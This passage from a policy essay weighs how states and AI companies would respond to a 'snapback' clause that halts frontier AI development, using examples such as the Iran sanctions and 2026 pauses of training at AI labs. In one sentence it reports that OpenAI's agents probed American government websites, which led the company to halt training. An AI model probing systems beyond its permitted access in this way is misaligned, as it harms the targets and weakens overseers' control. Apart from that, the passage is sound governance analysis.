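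Waiting worked for the Americans at Krasnoyarsk because one radar did not upset the nuclear balance, but AI rivals could not wait safely. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and a violator that carried on alone for two years could gain far more than that. An accused state that merely wanted to avoid a long quarrel might give in only after finishing the important part of its project.

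The United States, which would in practice lead the consortium, would have different incentives depending on what triggered the closure. After a violation by another country, the closure would stop America's competitors while the consortium carried on, so the United States would probably enforce it eagerly. After an incident, the consortium would have to stop too, and the United States would give up more than anyone else. The other members could punish it for refusing, since American companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their best chips. But that would take months to have a serious effect, and the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on American protection. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could also block enforcement against itself.

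Private developers have much less freedom than states to defy a closure openly, because their governments can use police and courts to enforce it. There are also few of them, so a government can quickly contact them all. The China Focus essay estimates that about two dozen organisations in the United States and China hold the chips and models at the frontier, and contrasts them with the 50,000 exporters that American controls on Chinese goods had to cover.

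A company would be more likely to lobby its government, move the work abroad or look for a gap in the rules. The same essay reports that 81 per cent of Japanese multinationals in China took some step to reduce their political risks between 2012 and 2022, but only about a fifth pulled out. Many kept their Chinese operations while expanding elsewhere. Even governments that want to control their companies can miss some of what they do. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two of the countries with the best means of stopping them.

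### What states and companies would do in advance

Everyone would know about the clause from the day the field opened, and many would prepare for it. A developer that expected a closure would start its largest training run early and save copies of the model often. It might also buy more chips than it needed. If enough developers did this, they would speed up the work that the closure was meant to slow.

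Finke describes a similar effect at the end of an agreement, when developers who are confident that the limits will expire use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development. A thirty-day halt could have the same effect on a smaller scale. Engineers could spend the month cleaning data and testing code, then start a better training run on the thirty-first day. The members would still gain a month to examine the danger, but AI progress would slow by less than a month.

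Governments would hedge too, and they could do so legally. A country that fears losing access to foreign chips and models has a good reason to develop its own. Once it has them, it moves from the first row of the earlier table to the fourth. The China Focus essay argues that American export controls gave China such a reason by strengthening its leaders' belief that they should not rely on any other power in sectors critical to national security. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, so the controls at most added to its motivation.

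In 2026 the United States applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. MacCarthy called the power to do this a "kill switch" and predicted that Washington would have trouble persuading other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might disappear overnight. He wrote this in an opinion piece soon after the event, so it doesn't show how many governments changed their plans. But a snapback clause would formalise the same risk, and any country that signed would want a second supplier.

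Companies might also invest too little. Suppose a data centre for frontier training costs $10 billion and would earn $3 billion a year for five years, or $15 billion in all. If any one of five consortium members could close the field for good, the chance of a mistaken closure would be 23 per cent a year, using the earlier false-alarm figures. Expected earnings would fall to about $7.3 billion, so nobody would build the data centre. If two members had to agree, the chance would be about 2 per cent a year and expected earnings would be about $14.1 billion. The real loss would be smaller, since the owner could still use the chips to run existing models.

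Iran's experience after 2015 shows how companies behave when their permission to do business can be withdrawn. Most large European banks stayed out of Iran even after the UN and EU sanctions ended. BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay the American authorities $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing new business involving Iran.

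The French oil company Total made a bolder commitment but spent little on it. In July 2017 it signed a contract to develop part of the South Pars gas field. The first stage was expected to cost about $2 billion, and Total's share was half. When the United States left the nuclear deal ten months later, Total said it had spent less than €40 million, and it withdrew that summer.

These companies feared the American sanctions far more than the UN clause. Some American sanctions had never been lifted, and a new president could restore the rest with a signature. Iran also had corrupt institutions and weak banks, which would have discouraged investors anyway. So we can't tell from the Iranian case how much investment a snapback clause prevents by itself, though it does show that a company may sign a contract under a revocable permission and then delay the spending.

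That caution would affect compliance as well as profits. Iran received less investment than its government had promised voters, so it had less to lose when the E3 threatened to bring the sanctions back. If an AI opening also brought countries less than they expected, they would have less reason to comply when it closed. The members could encourage investment by keeping provisional halts short, requiring strong evidence for lasting closures, and compensating companies after false alarms. Each measure would also reduce the countries' urge to hedge.

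### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 gave developers a real reason to stop training, though no international agreement required it. In September, the Center for American Progress reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training on their new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again after its agents had probed American government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

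These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt frontier training without collapsing, and that a bad enough scare can make it want to. They are weaker evidence about a return to exclusivity, because both companies chose when to stop and restart, and they were responding to failures of their own models, not to an order to halt for a year because of an accident at a competitor.

A promise to stop can also fail before anyone tests it. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which it could do because it had made the pledge only to itself. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

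Its reasoning fits the condition for obedience, since a developer that stops loses much more when its rivals carry on. A binding halt for every developer would remove that objection. The laboratories seem to agree, at least in general terms. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Companies may be less enthusiastic about such a mechanism once it exists, but the letter suggests that some would accept a rule that also bound their competitors.

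The American government was much less willing. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the end of the month President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would face only some embarrassment, so the penalty in the condition is close to zero.

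Yet the same administration had taken Anthropic's models off the market and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, so it was evidently willing to restrain American companies when it made the decision alone. This suggests that it would object most to a halt that another country could start, which is the main feature of a snapback clause. Bessent's remark leaves a little more room for the American position to change, because he gave China's behaviour as his reason. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation could therefore change it, or that it might stay the same whatever China did.

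China's attitude is harder to read. President Xi said in 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many took as a statement of Chinese conditions. In it, CCTV called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, and said that the United States must first prove that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, which could carry news of an incident quickly but doesn't oblige anyone to stop training.

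If China holds to the conditions in the CCTV post, it would almost certainly reject a closure that stopped Chinese developers while an American-led consortium continued. After an incident, it might consider a halt that also applied to the consortium, because that would look less like an attempt to win the race. Washington would then have to accept restraints on its own leading project, which it was refusing to do in 2026.
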